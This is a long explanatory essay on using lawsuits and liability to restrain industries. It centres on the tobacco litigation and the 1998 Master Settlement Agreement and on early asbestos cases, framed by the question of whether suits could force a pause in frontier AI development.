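# Lawsuits and liability as a means of restraining industries, from tobacco to frontier AI

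## How a lawsuit can change what an industry does

Regulation through litigation is the use of lawsuits to change how an industry behaves, either in place of statutes and agency rules or alongside them. In the United States, injured people, cities and state governments have sued social media companies and the makers of cigarettes, asbestos, lead paint, opioid painkillers and firearms, often because they thought legislatures had done too little. More recently they have sued AI companies, and in 2026 some plaintiffs asked courts to restrain how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, develops its models. Those requests interest people who want a pause, which is a voluntary or ordered halt or deliberate slowing in the training of more capable frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models). Whether lawsuits could bring about a pause depends partly on the law and partly on how earlier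 industries responded to being sued.

### The law behind the cases

A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which a court can award damages or order conduct to stop. The most familiar tort is negligence, in which a person or company fails to take reasonable care and somebody gets hurt as a result. Under strict liability, the injured person must prove that a defective product or a dangerous activity caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Product liability draws on both ideas to make a manufacturer or seller liable for injury from a defective design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning. A manufacturer usually has to pay for a manufacturing fault however careful it was, while disputes over designs and warnings tend to depend on what a reasonable manufacturer would have done.

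Governments often sue over public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. They can sue to stop the interference or to have it abated, which means the defendant removes it or pays for its removal. In *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance*, Kendrick traces the claim to medieval England, where the Crown used it to clear obstructions from roads and waterways. To explain why it might reach modern products, she imagines a truck driver who, through no fault of his own, has to leave his trailer sticking out into the road. He can't move it, but he still has to take reasonable steps to protect other drivers. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that acted reasonably when it sold a product may have a duty to reduce the product's danger once that danger becomes plain.

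Not every court accepts this. Some states require that the defendant still control whatever is causing the nuisance, and a manufacturer rarely controls a product after selling it. But as Kendrick points out, public nuisance lets public authorities act before the harm occurs. They can have an obstacle removed before anyone crashes into it, whereas a person suing for negligence generally has to wait until she is injured. This matters a good deal for a technology whose worst feared harms lie in the future.

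It also matters who sues. An injured person can sue over her own injury, while a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue on behalf of the state and its residents. Cities, counties and tribes have brought similar suits. Engstrom and Rabin (2021), in *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*, give two reasons why governments did better against cigarette companies than individual smokers had. Jurors tended to blame smokers for smoking, but that objection didn't apply to a state. The companies could also outspend almost any individual, and many lawyers dropped their cases rather than face years of expensive litigation, but a state with good outside lawyers could keep going.

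Those outside lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the client recovers and nothing if the case fails. State legal offices are short of staff and money, and *Public-Private Litigation for Health* (Vertinsky and Guttman, 2021) argues that private firms supply something like research and development by looking for patterns of misconduct and paying to develop new legal theories about them. (Guttman is a lawyer who has worked on cases alongside state attorneys general.) The public gives up part of the money recovered in exchange for this work. Mississippi's lawyers took 35 percent of its tobacco settlement, while fees and costs came to less than 10 percent of a $26 billion opioid settlement.

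Claimants can pool their cases. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everybody in the same position. In multidistrict litigation, one federal judge handles the early stages of many separate suits together; more than 3,000 opioid suits by cities and counties ended up in one such proceeding. Pooling gives the defendant far more to lose at once. It also lets claimants share the cost of experts and of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

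If the claimant wins, the court can award damages to compensate for harm, and sometimes punitive damages to punish reckless conduct. It can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A temporary injunction applies while the case is pending. Many large cases end in a settlement instead. Conduct terms are the parts of a settlement or judgment that change how the company behaves, rather than what it pays.

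Two kinds of legislation can stop a suit before it gets that far. The first is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, including state tort claims. Kendrick reports general agreement that regulation alone does not displace tort claims unless it deals with the disputed matter very specifically. The second is statutory immunity, which is more direct because the legislature itself bars specified lawsuits against an industry.

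### What a firm weighs

The simplest theory of how liability changes behavior needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose a company can spend $2 million on a precaution that removes a 1-in-100 chance of an accident, and suppose the accident would cost it $300 million in damages. The expected payment is 0.01 × $300 million, or $3 million, so the precaution is the cheaper choice. In general, a company that cares only about money takes the precaution when

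*B* < *p* × *D*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p* the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and *D* the damages the company expects to pay.

*D* can be much smaller than the harm. If the victims have only an even chance of winning in court, the expected payment in the example falls to $1.5 million, and the company saves money by skipping the precaution. The same thing happens when the harm exceeds the company's assets, since it cannot pay more than it has.

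At a February 2000 conference, recorded in the Manhattan Institute's *Regulation Through Litigation*, the federal appeals judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi defended using liability to control risk. He thought that businesses could reliably decide how much safety is worth buying, provided they pay when they get it wrong, but that courts and agencies could not. This only partly helps advocates of a pause, because liability of this kind puts a price on risk but leaves the decision with the company, which may choose to take the risk and pay.

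The economist W. Kip Viscusi told the same conference that he and his colleagues had compared industries' liability costs with their patents and new products. They found that low and moderate liability went with more innovation, but liability that was very high relative to an industry's sales shut innovation down. He had also looked for a deterrent effect from punitive damages, in data that included toxic accidents and accidental deaths, and found none. That result calls for some caution because large punitive awards are rare, so any effect would be hard to see in aggregate figures. The conference's sponsors also included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for the kinds of companies that face these lawsuits.

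In another experiment, Viscusi gave about 500 mock jurors cases in which a company had weighed the cost of a safety feature against its benefits and decided not to add it. The jurors punished these companies more harshly than companies that had done no analysis. A firm that writes down such an analysis may therefore face higher damages if the document comes out in discovery, which gives it an incentive not to examine the risks too closely.

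### Five routes from lawsuit to restraint

A lawsuit can restrain an industry by raising its costs and prices, as damages do, but also by exposing its internal documents, producing a court order or settlement terms that limit its conduct, driving away insurers and investors, or putting pressure on legislatures. Most big cases have several of these effects at once, which is one reason it is hard to tell what any particular case achieved.

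**Costs and prices.** A company that has to pay for harm passes some of the cost on to its customers, some of whom then buy less. In *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, Viscusi and Hersch (2010) calculate that the states' tobacco settlements work like a tax of about 40 cents on each pack, because the companies' annual payments fall when cigarette sales fall. They put the price elasticity of demand for cigarettes between −0.4 and −0.7, meaning that a 10 percent rise in price cuts sales by roughly 4 to 7 percent. Raising prices works less well when customers can switch to substitutes. Engstrom and Rabin regard price as a weak means of curbing opioid use and stress how readily users can switch to the black market.

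A lawsuit can force a company to disclose internal documents. To prove wrongdoing, a claimant often has to show what the company knew and when, so her lawyers ask for memos, test results and marketing plans. Minnesota's suit against the cigarette companies produced about 35 million pages. Later claimants and regulators can reuse such material, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did in 1996 when it claimed authority over cigarettes. But judges can seal the documents, and in 2021 Engstrom and Rabin noted that much of what the opioid companies had disclosed was still secret. Vertinsky and Guttman add that lawyers and officials who measure success in dollars have little reason to turn down a good settlement offer for the sake of a public record.

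A company may agree in a settlement to terms that no claimant had asked a court to impose. The 1998 tobacco settlement, for instance, banned cartoon characters in advertisements. Such terms bind only the companies that sign, and an injunction binds only the defendants in the case, so competitors may carry on as before. Kendrick observes that officials seem to prefer suits that yield large sums from defendants able to pay over suits that yield injunctions, although she adds that the activities that cost a state the most may also be the ones with the richest defendants. A pause in AI development would require a court order or a promise from the company, because a payment alone would not oblige it to stop.

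**Insurance and capital.** An insurer that expects many claims can charge more, exclude the risk from its policies or stop offering cover. Lenders and shareholders can demand a higher return or put their money elsewhere. Viscusi and Hersch cite a study of daily share prices in which unfavorable news lowered tobacco companies' returns. Business partners sometimes react in the same way. McKesson, a large drug distributor, stopped shipping controlled substances to a West Virginia pharmacy after one of its managers read a brief in a lawsuit against the pharmacy. The pharmacy soon closed, although no court had ordered it to close or McKesson to stop the shipments.

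Lawsuits can also lead governments to protect an industry. Several states had sold bonds backed by their future tobacco payments. An Illinois verdict of $10.2 billion, which the state's supreme court later overturned, threatened Philip Morris's ability to make those payments. The bonds lost about a fifth of their value, and the states had a financial reason to want the company to survive.

A lawsuit can put pressure on legislatures by drawing press coverage to a problem and giving politicians evidence to cite. It can also lead the industry to seek a deal with legislators. In 1997 and 1998, the cigarette companies were prepared to accept federal legislation in exchange for protection from class actions and punitive damages, but they withdrew their support when Congress dropped the protection. Lawsuits can also provoke a backlash, and the one against the gun suits led to a statute that shielded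 gun makers.

### Paying, disclosing, selling differently, stopping

However a lawsuit puts pressure on a company, the company can pay, disclose what it knows, change how it sells the product (through warnings, age limits or restrictions on advertising), or stop making it. The tobacco litigation led to the first three, but cigarettes stayed on the market, and about one American adult in seven still smoked when Engstrom and Rabin wrote.

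A frontier AI developer could compensate victims, publish its safety tests and restrict who may use its chatbot while still training a more capable model. Those changes might be valuable, and some might make training safer or slower, but they would not satisfy someone who wants a pause on AI development because she thinks the danger lies in building the next model.

The resemblance is imperfect, because somebody who asks a court for a pause is asking it to prevent the creation of a product rather than to end the sale of one that has already hurt people. The closest example in the evidence above is probably contraception. Viscusi told the 2000 conference that very high liability costs in the 1980s led pharmaceutical companies to stop innovating in anything to do with contraception or birth. They stopped without a court order because the expected damages were too large relative to the sales.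 The example shows that liability can halt research, but indiscriminately, since the companies abandoned whole lines of work, including any safer products they might have found.

### The dispute over litigation as policy

Scholars disagree about whether lawsuits are a good way to make policy. Jacobson and Warner (1999), in *Litigation and public health policy making*, concluded that litigation is a "second-best solution." They thought that public health goals are generally easier to reach directly, through politics, and that legislation and sustained regulation should be the foundation of tobacco control. They saw lawsuits as a complement, since the tobacco cases had started a national debate and might well change the political agenda. Their ranking has plenty of support, because tort law looks backward, can be slow and unpredictable, and depends on enormous investments in legal work, as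 even the defenders of litigation admit.

The best solution, however, may not be available. In *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation*, Luff (2015) compares courts with agencies and markets, which might have done the job instead, and argues that courts have been better at producing technical information and can avoid barriers that block the other two. Kendrick similarly defends public nuisance as a response to regulators who have underperformed. Jacobson and Warner could accept much of this. The remaining dispute is over how often the political process is blocked rather than just slow, which will differ from one industry to the next.

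Engstrom and Rabin think the choice between litigation and regulation is mostly a false one. They argue that a lawsuit can draw attention to a problem, show through discovery who was responsible, and turn public opinion, which makes it possible to pass regulation that had been politically impossible. They point out that Philip Morris was the second most admired corporation in America in a 1990 survey and had the worst reputation in a 1999 survey. Unfavorable opinions of the tobacco industry rose from 58 percent in 1980 to 75 percent in 1996. In 2016, 10 percent of survey respondents held drug companies mainly responsible for painkiller abuse. In 2019, after thousands of suits, 63 percent assigned them a great deal of the blame.

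These figures are consistent with the theory but don't establish it. The first state tobacco suit dates from 1994, so much of the change between 1980 and 1996 may have come before it. The two opioid polls asked different questions, since a person can blame several parties a great deal but hold only one mainly responsible. Some regulation was also already under way. Thirty-eight states passed substantial cigarette tax increases between 1988 and 1998, a period that began six years before the states started suing, and some towns restricted smoking in public places without obvious prompting from the courts. Engstrom and Rabin call their conclusions tentative and accept that litigation sometimes has no effect on regulation, sometimes provokes a backlash and sometimes crowds out political action altogether.

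Lawsuits that help change an industry may still do little for the people it hurt. Gregory Keating, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, agrees that failed private suits helped bring about the more successful public ones. But he stresses that the states collected the money, and that most of the individual victims never held the companies to account.

Viscusi objects to how the tobacco settlement was made, and his objection would stand even if every lawsuit improved public health. He and Hersch argue that the settlement imposed what amounted to a tax without the legislative vote a tax normally requires, and advertising rules without the public comment that normally precedes regulation. A small group of attorneys general and companies negotiated it in secret. No trial had finished, so no court had decided that the states' claims were sound. Firms that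 entered the market later, and so could not have deceived anybody, had to pay as well. If the aim was to recover the cost of smoking, it would have been more open to tax cigarettes at the point of sale, an option Brookings' *Smoke and Mirrors* names.

Viscusi's objection is partly answered by the fact that legislatures could have acted. Congress tried to settle the matter in 1997 and 1998 and failed. The settlement did not prevent it from acting afterward, and in 2009 it gave the FDA authority over cigarettes, in a law that Viscusi and Hersch themselves trace back to the earlier attempts. Kendrick adds that damages awarded in any class action or mass-tort case also set a standard for a whole industry, so the complaint that judges are legislating applies to much more than suits by governments. This seems right, but it answers the charge that courts exceed their role better than it answers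 the charge of secrecy, because a settlement negotiated in private may lack the published reasons and right of appeal that come with a judge's ruling.

Kendrick also concedes that politicians who know a lawsuit is possible may prefer to wait for the damage and sue over it later, because regulation loses votes and suing an unpopular company doesn't. In a 2021 opioid trial, a New York jury assigned most of the blame to drug companies and 10 percent to the state of New York, which was supposed to monitor excessive prescriptions.

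## Tobacco, from lost cases to the 1998 settlement

Ira Charles Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, sued the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds in St. Louis in March 1954. His case never reached a verdict, and for about four decades nobody else who sued over a smoker's illness collected any money from the industry. The number of these cases is uncertain. Engstrom and Rabin give estimates of 275 to 350, more than 700, and 813. C. Steven Yerrid, a lawyer who later helped represent Florida, puts the number above 800 in the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*.

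Other manufacturers were losing badly in the same courts. Levin (1987), in *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation*, contrasted the cigarette companies with Manville, an asbestos company, and A. H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device. Injury claims had driven both into bankruptcy.

### Why smokers lost

At trial the companies argued that smokers had knowingly accepted the risk, but also that nobody had proved cigarettes cause cancer. These arguments were hard to reconcile, but the inconsistency didn't matter to jurors who already blamed smokers. Many smokers had at least heard bad things about cigarettes, unlike women injured by contraceptive devices, who usually had no idea the devices were dangerous. From 1966 every pack also carried a warning. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, an article about federal tobacco law, counts the warning among the companies' long-run gains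 from the 1965 act that required it, because they could point to it in court.

Few claimants reached a jury, in large part because of the companies' spending. A 1977 industry memo stated the policy: "refuse to settle any case for any amount." Three years later, R.J. Reynolds staff explained in a confidential paper that if the industry lost or settled even one case, thousands of people might come forward, and paying them even small sums would cost too much.

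Their reasoning holds up. A company facing a single $400,000 claim should settle for anything less than the cost of a trial. If it expects one payment to attract 10,000 more claims of the same size, it has $4 billion at stake and can sensibly spend far more than $400,000 to win the first case.

Company lawyers used much of the money to make cases expensive for the other side. They questioned claimants' neighbors, former spouses and childhood friends under oath, and asked about churchgoing and personal hygiene. One woman dropped her suits after days of questions on subjects including her infertility and her adopted son's suicide. Most claimants' lawyers worked alone, and judges usually granted the companies protective orders that kept them from sharing documents with lawyers in similar cases, so each had to start from nothing. By December 1996 the companies had gone to trial only 21 times.

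### *Cipollone* and the federal warning label

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942, sued three cigarette companies in New Jersey in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. Before she died, the companies' lawyers questioned her for four days, even asking whether she bit her fingernails. Her husband continued the case, and after a four-month trial the jury awarded him $400,000 for his own losses. It found that Liggett, one of the three companies, had failed to warn smokers before 1966 and had broken promises in its advertising about the safety of its cigarettes. But it also found Cipollone 80 percent responsible for her illness, so her estate received nothing. The jury rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy.

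The companies also argued that the federal labeling laws preempted the family's claims. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how far two of these laws reached. The 1965 law barred anyone from requiring a "statement" about smoking and health on a pack or in an advertisement beyond the federal one. Seven justices read this as stopping legislatures and agencies from requiring other warnings, but not as barring damages claims. In 1969 Congress replaced the wording on advertisements with a ban on any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" that state law imposed on advertising or promotion.

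The justices split three ways over the 1969 wording. Four of them reasoned that a duty enforced through damages is also a requirement, so they went through the claims one at a time. Three thought the law barred none of the claims and two thought it barred all of them, so the group of four decided the result. The Court ruled six to three that smokers could no longer argue that the companies should have put more or clearer warnings in their advertising after 1969, and seven to two that they could still sue over broken promises, conspiracy, and lies or the deliberate concealment of facts. The line was not easy to apply, and the Congressional Research Service notes that both sides in *Altria v. Good*, a later fraud case, relied on *Cipollone*.

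After the 1992 ruling, smokers could still sue a company for failing to warn them before 1969 or for breaking a promise. They could also sue it for lying or hiding what it knew, but the jury in Cipollone's case had rejected that claim, and proving it would take internal documents. Cipollone's son, who had taken over the case after both his parents died, dropped it that November. His lawyers had spent more than $500,000, not counting their own time, and costs in a similar case had passed $5 million.

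### Sending the companies the medical bill

Evidence of that kind began to appear within a year. From 1993, whistleblowers released papers about the companies' efforts to manipulate nicotine, suppress information on health risks and aim advertising at children. One of them, the Kentucky paralegal Merrell Williams, released papers from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson.

Two new kinds of lawsuit followed in 1994. In *Castano v. American Tobacco*, about 60 law firms, many of which had made large sums from asbestos cases, put in $100,000 each and sued on behalf of some 90 million smokers. They asked for help with quitting and for medical checks rather than damages for illness, so they did not have to prove what had made each smoker sick. A trial judge let the class action go ahead, but an appeals court ended it in 1996 because state laws varied too much for a single trial.

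The other new lawsuit came from Mississippi. Its attorney general, Michael Moore, sued in May 1994 to recover what the state had spent on treating poor smokers, an idea he credits to a law school classmate, Mike Lewis. He argued that the companies' deception had wronged the public as well as the people who smoked. That took away the companies' favorite defense, that smokers had chosen to take the risk, because the state had made no such choice.

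One objection is that someone who pays another person's medical bills can usually recover only what that person could have recovered, and smokers had recovered nothing. Moore answered that the state had suffered a separate wrong. Engstrom and Rabin call the theory novel and wholly untested, and Rabin had earlier called its foundation shaky. Florida's legislators tried to strengthen the state's claim with a law authorizing it to recover the money. According to *Reducing Tobacco Use*, the Surgeon General's 2000 report, the industry and its allies challenged that law under the state constitution before Florida could use it.

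The states' suits could put pressure on the industry even if their legal theory was wrong. In 1995 judges in Mississippi and Minnesota refused to dismiss the suits, so the states could begin discovery. Other states copied Mississippi, and most had sued by the summer of 1997. *Lawsuits Facing the Cigarette Industry*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted cases of every kind and found that the number pending against each of the five largest companies rose about tenfold on average from 1994 through 1997. The industry's legal fees passed $600 million a year.

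For four decades the tobacco companies' defense had depended on all of them refusing to settle. Liggett, which had only about 2 percent of the market, was the first to give in. In March 1997 it agreed to pay the states a quarter of its pretax income for 25 years and to print on its packs that smoking is addictive. It also handed over notes that its lawyers had taken at meetings with the other companies' lawyers.

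### The documents

The states' lawyers learned through discovery that the industry had paid for research meant to mislead people about the dangers of smoking. Company papers described teenagers as "replacement" smokers for customers who died or quit. Other papers showed that the companies had hidden what they knew about the risks of "light" cigarettes and had misused attorney-client privilege to keep damaging material out of court.

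Minnesota took its case furthest, settling with the companies in May 1998, during closing arguments, for about $6.5 billion. The companies also had to keep the documents open to the public for ten years in two depositories, one in Minnesota and one in Guildford, England. The national settlement later that year required them to put the documents online. By about 2007 more than 47 million pages were public, according to *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*. That study used about 1,000 of the documents to reconstruct how the companies coordinated their political work around the world.

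Regulators, historians and health researchers drew on the archive. By 2019 it had contributed to more than 1,000 scientific papers, news reports, documentaries and government publications. *The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco* compared China's official cigarette imports with the sales in British American Tobacco's records. The company had sold far more than the official figures recorded, and its papers called the smuggled part "transit" trade.

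The record is incomplete because the companies destroyed some documents and withheld others as legally privileged, including drafts of what they told a scientific committee advising the FDA. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* found close coordination in the companies' approach to that committee, but noted that the documents could not prove it had changed the committee's report. Disclosure was also limited to the defendants. Japan Tobacco was not a party to the national settlement, and *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* lists this lack of transparency among the company's advantages over its competitors.

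Even so, the release of the documents is probably the clearest example of something that would not have happened without the lawsuits. Whistleblowers had leaked some papers on their own, but far fewer, and no legislature or agency was demanding the rest.

Campaigners helped to keep this material in use. Richard Daynard, a law professor, ran the Tobacco Products Liability Project, which encouraged people to sue the companies and helped plaintiffs' lawyers, who had fared badly working alone, learn from one another. He was also one of the lawyers on a brief in *Cipollone* for six former surgeons general. In 1997 he and Graham Kelder pointed out that the head of the FDA had relied mainly on a document from *Cipollone* when he announced in February 1994 that he had growing evidence of nicotine manipulation. Although its plaintiffs received nothing, the case had helped to start the FDA's attempt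 to regulate cigarettes.

It's harder to say how much the project changed. Moore got his idea from a classmate, and his lawyers brought their own money and expertise. Because the strategy that finally worked came from outside the project, I think it would be too generous to credit any one campaigner with the result. Still, somebody had to keep attention on the subject through the years when every case failed.

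### The deal that Congress did not pass

In June 1997 the companies and the attorneys general agreed on a national settlement worth $368.5 billion. The companies would accept FDA regulation and targets for reducing teenage smoking in return for broad protection from future class actions. Only Congress could grant that protection or give the FDA the power, so the agreement needed a statute. Senator John McCain proposed one in April 1998.

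Health advocates disagreed about whether to trade legal protection for regulation. Supporters could point to measures they had sought for years without success. Opponents based their case partly on what had happened in 1965. *Compromise or Capitulation?* recounts that Congress got its warning label by barring states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising, which blocked local efforts for decades. In the opponents' view, the companies accept short-term losses to protect their long-term interests, and a promise of immunity is likely to outlast whatever they give up for it.

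The bill failed, and the attorneys general went back to negotiate a settlement that needed no vote in Congress. HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* compares the bill and the settlement.

| | National deal and McCain bill, 1997–98 | Master Settlement Agreement, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | $2.5 billion a year set aside for tobacco control | $1.5 billion for a foundation; states free to spend their own payments as they like |
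| Teenage smoking | Penalties of up to $2 billion a year unless it fell 30% in 5 years and 60% in 10 | No penalty tied to smoking rates |
| Regulation | Broad FDA powers over manufacture, distribution and marketing | None |
| Legal protection | In the 1997 version, broad protection from future class actions | Ended the states' own claims, present and future |

Accounts differ on why the bill failed. Viscusi and Hersch stress that Congress took out the legal protection. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* attributes the failure to demands for money that grew until the companies would no longer accept them. Both could easily be true, since the companies were being asked to pay more for less legal protection.

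With hindsight, the protection in the 1997 deal might have been worth giving. The biggest class action that survived was *Engle*, in Florida, where a jury awarded about $145 billion in punitive damages. The state's supreme court threw out the award in 2006 but let former class members sue one at a time and rely on the jury's findings against the companies. Those suits had produced a little over $800 million in judgments paid by October 2018, and class members had received another $710 million through a trust fund. A Louisiana class action won more than $240 million for programs to help smokers quit. These amounts total less than $2 billion, and the 1997 deal might not have stopped *Engle*, because that case had already begun. Without the deal, the FDA had to wait another 11 years for its powers.

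But nobody in 1997 knew how the class actions would turn out. The threat of them had also helped bring the companies to negotiate, and an advocate who gave up that threat could not expect to regain it if the FDA proved timid.

### The Master Settlement Agreement

By the time the bill failed, the companies had already settled with the four states closest to trial. Mississippi settled first, for $3.4 billion, in July 1997, less than a week before its trial was due to begin. Florida got $11.3 billion and a ban on billboards and on cigarette machines that children could reach. The four settlements totaled about $40 billion over 25 years. In November 1998, the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states for roughly $206 billion, also over 25 years.

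The companies gave up billboards and advertising aimed at children, and accepted limits on brand sponsorship. Pack, Healton and Galea (2020), in *Maximizing Public Benefit From Opioid Settlement Resources*, also credit the agreement with sharply reducing paid placement of cigarettes in films and on television. The companies had to curtail their lobbying and close the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had argued the industry's case in politics and science. However, the companies kept the right to form new trade associations, and Engstrom and Rabin cite evidence that some manufacturers at times ignored the advertising limits.

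Manufacturers that didn't sign the agreement owed the states nothing, so they could sell cigarettes for less and take customers from the companies that had signed. The agreement therefore let other manufacturers join later and make payments of their own, and states passed laws requiring those that stayed out to set money aside for each cigarette they sold. Viscusi and Hersch object to these charges on newcomers, but the charges made the settlement bearable for the large companies, which could then raise prices without losing much business to cheaper brands. Competition from rivals comes up again in Meta's 2026 settlement with the states.

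### What higher prices did to smoking

The companies passed the cost on to smokers. Engstrom and Rabin, citing the Truth Initiative, the foundation the settlement created, and other health groups, report that the companies raised prices by more than $1.10 a pack between 1998 and 2000. Viscusi and Hersch's estimate of about 40 cents covers only the part of the settlement that works like a tax. The settlement's true effect probably lies between the two, because the companies might have raised prices somewhat without it, but could also have raised them by more than the payments cost.

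The effect on sales depends on the starting price and on how sensitive smokers are to price. If the elasticity *e* stays constant, then

sales after ÷ sales before = (price after ÷ price before)^*e*

Researchers have found that a 10 percent rise in price reduces smoking by 3 to 5 percent, so *e* lies between about −0.3 and −0.5. Suppose, for illustration, that a pack cost $2 before the settlement. A rise of 40 cents is then 20 percent and reduces sales by 5 to 9 percent. A rise of $1.10 is 55 percent and reduces sales by 12 to 20 percent. If the starting price was higher, both reductions would be smaller.

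The fall in smoking should grow over time, because addicted people take a while to respond to higher prices. Teenagers are especially sensitive to price, and nearly 90 percent of adult smokers started by the age of 18, so some of the benefit comes from people who never start. But smokers are poorer than average, so much of the money the companies owed for deceiving smokers has come from low-income smokers paying higher prices.

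Studies of actual smoking support the calculation. Frank Sloan and Justin Trogdon found in 2004 that the settlements had significantly reduced smoking, mostly by raising retail prices. The Surgeon General's 2014 report also concluded that litigation had reduced tobacco use by raising prices. Both findings imply that the advertising limits can explain little of the measured reduction.

However, this added to a long decline. Cigarette consumption per adult peaked in 1964, the year of the Surgeon General's first report on smoking and health and 30 years before any state sued. About 42 percent of adults smoked in the early 1960s, compared with 14 percent when Engstrom and Rabin wrote. Restrictions on indoor smoking multiplied from the early 1990s, and California banned smoking in bars in 1998, so anyone who simply compares smoking before and after the settlement will credit it with some of those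 laws' effects.

Lawsuits contributed to at least one of the restrictions. In 1997 the companies settled a class action by about 60,000 flight attendants who had breathed passengers' smoke at work. They agreed to support a ban on smoking on all flights to and from the United States, which Congress later passed. They also paid $300 million to set up a research foundation.

Legislatures can also raise cigarette prices through taxes, without a lawsuit. Spread evenly over 25 years, the states' $246 billion comes to a little under $10 billion a year. In fiscal year 2019 the states expected $27.3 billion from the settlements and tobacco taxes combined. Actual settlement payments vary with sales, but taxes were probably bringing in well over half of that total, and so adding more to the price of a pack than the settlements did. Most states had raised their tobacco taxes substantially in the decade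 before 1998. Most of the settlement's measured benefit therefore came from higher prices, the effect that legislatures could most easily have produced on their own.

### What the states did not win

The agreement did not require states to spend the money on tobacco control, and from 2000 to 2019 they put only 2.6 percent of their settlement and tobacco tax revenue into preventing smoking or helping people quit. New York spent $700,000 on sprinklers for a public golf course, and North Carolina gave $42 million to tobacco farmers for "modernization and marketing." Pack and colleagues cited this record as a warning for the opioid settlements. In the ABA Journal's *Up in Smoke*, the law professor Linda Eads calls the tobacco litigation "a failure of historic proportions."

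That goes too far if the price effect is real, because higher prices reduce smoking however the states spend the money. The states' spending was also defensible, since they had paid smokers' medical bills for years with money that could have gone to things like roads and libraries. The more serious problem is that the payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, which gives every state a financial interest in people continuing to smoke.

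The foundation did better with a national advertising campaign called truth, which it says kept more than 2.5 million young people from smoking between 2015 and 2018. The foundation was judging its own work, so this estimate warrants some caution. *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth* found a return on each dollar comparable to that of other tobacco prevention campaigns.

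Individual smokers gained little from the settlement, even with access to the documents. Grady Carter, who had lost half a lung to cancer, won $750,000 in Florida in 1996. According to HHS, his was the first verdict that a tobacco company paid. By January 2007 the companies had paid only six such judgments. Outside the *Engle* cases, Philip Morris won 44 of the 68 cases that reached a verdict between 1999 and 2019.

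Unlike the states, the federal government took its case to a judgment. In 1999 it sued the companies under a racketeering law, hoping to recover about $289 billion it had spent on smokers' medical care. An appeals court decided in 2005 that the law allowed only remedies aimed at future conduct, so the government could not make the companies hand over their past profits, but it continued the case to seek a court order. After a nine-month trial with more than 200 witnesses, Judge Gladys Kessler found in August 2006 that the companies had committed fraud and racketeering. She barred them from calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar" and from misrepresenting their dangers, and ordered them to publish corrections.

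An appeals court upheld part of her judgment in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. After more than a decade of work, the government had an order that governed what the companies could say about cigarettes but did not limit how many they could make or sell.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the FDA had exceeded its powers when it first claimed authority over tobacco. Congress gave the agency that authority in 2009, in a law whose language HHS traces to the bill that failed in 1998. Cigarettes remained legal throughout, and Engstrom and Rabin wrote in 2021 that smoking was still killing more than 480,000 Americans a year.

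## Asbestos and the bankruptcy of its manufacturers

The cigarette companies paid the states and stayed in business, but lawsuits drove most of the leading asbestos manufacturers into bankruptcy. Clarence Borel brought the case that made this possible. He installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until he became too ill to work in 1969. At the end of a day his clothes were so dusty that he could barely pick them up without shaking them. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his coworkers believed it dissolved in the lungs. In 1969 doctors diagnosed asbestosis, a chronic and sometimes fatal lung disease, and a year later they found mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Borel sued eleven manufacturers and died before the trial.

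Borel's widow took over his case and won. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). The manufacturers had argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. The court answered that a manufacturer must know what an expert on its product would know, which means keeping up with the research and testing the product as thoroughly as the danger warrants. One witness said that "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and health had appeared before 1935. None of the companies had ever tested the effects of its insulation on the workers who installed it.

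The jury also found that Borel had been careless about his own safety. A similar finding kept Rose Cipollone's estate from being paid for her illness, but Borel's claim survived because it rested on strict liability. Under that rule, his conduct would have defeated the claim only if he had knowingly and unreasonably accepted the risk, and he hadn't known how serious it was.

Nobody could tell which company's dust had caused which part of the worker's disease, since every exposure added to the harm. The court therefore held the companies jointly and severally liable, so his widow could collect the full amount from any one of them. The jury had set the damages at $79,436. Four companies had already settled for a total of $20,902, which left the other six liable for $58,534. If five of those six had gone bankrupt, the sixth would have had to pay all of it.

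The ruling left manufacturers free to keep selling asbestos. The court accepted that insulation might be useful enough to justify its dangers, provided the manufacturer warned workers and let them decide whether to take the risk.

### The Sumner Simpson letters

Borel's jury had not found the companies grossly negligent, as Texas required for punitive damages. To meet that test, later claimants needed evidence of what the companies had known. Ron Motley, a South Carolina lawyer, kept losing cases because juries believed the companies had only recently learned of the danger. Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), a reprinted Reuters investigation, describes how, in a Newark courthouse in 1978, he found a list of exhibits from another worker's case. The list led him to the papers of Sumner Simpson, a former president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan,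 and he got a court order for them.

In 1935 the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Simpson whether she could at last print something about asbestosis. He sent her letter to Vandiver Brown, the secretary of Johns-Manville, commenting that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Brown agreed, and added that any article should use American data because they made the disease look milder than English reports did. The Supreme Court of New Jersey quotes the exchange at length in *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp* (1986).

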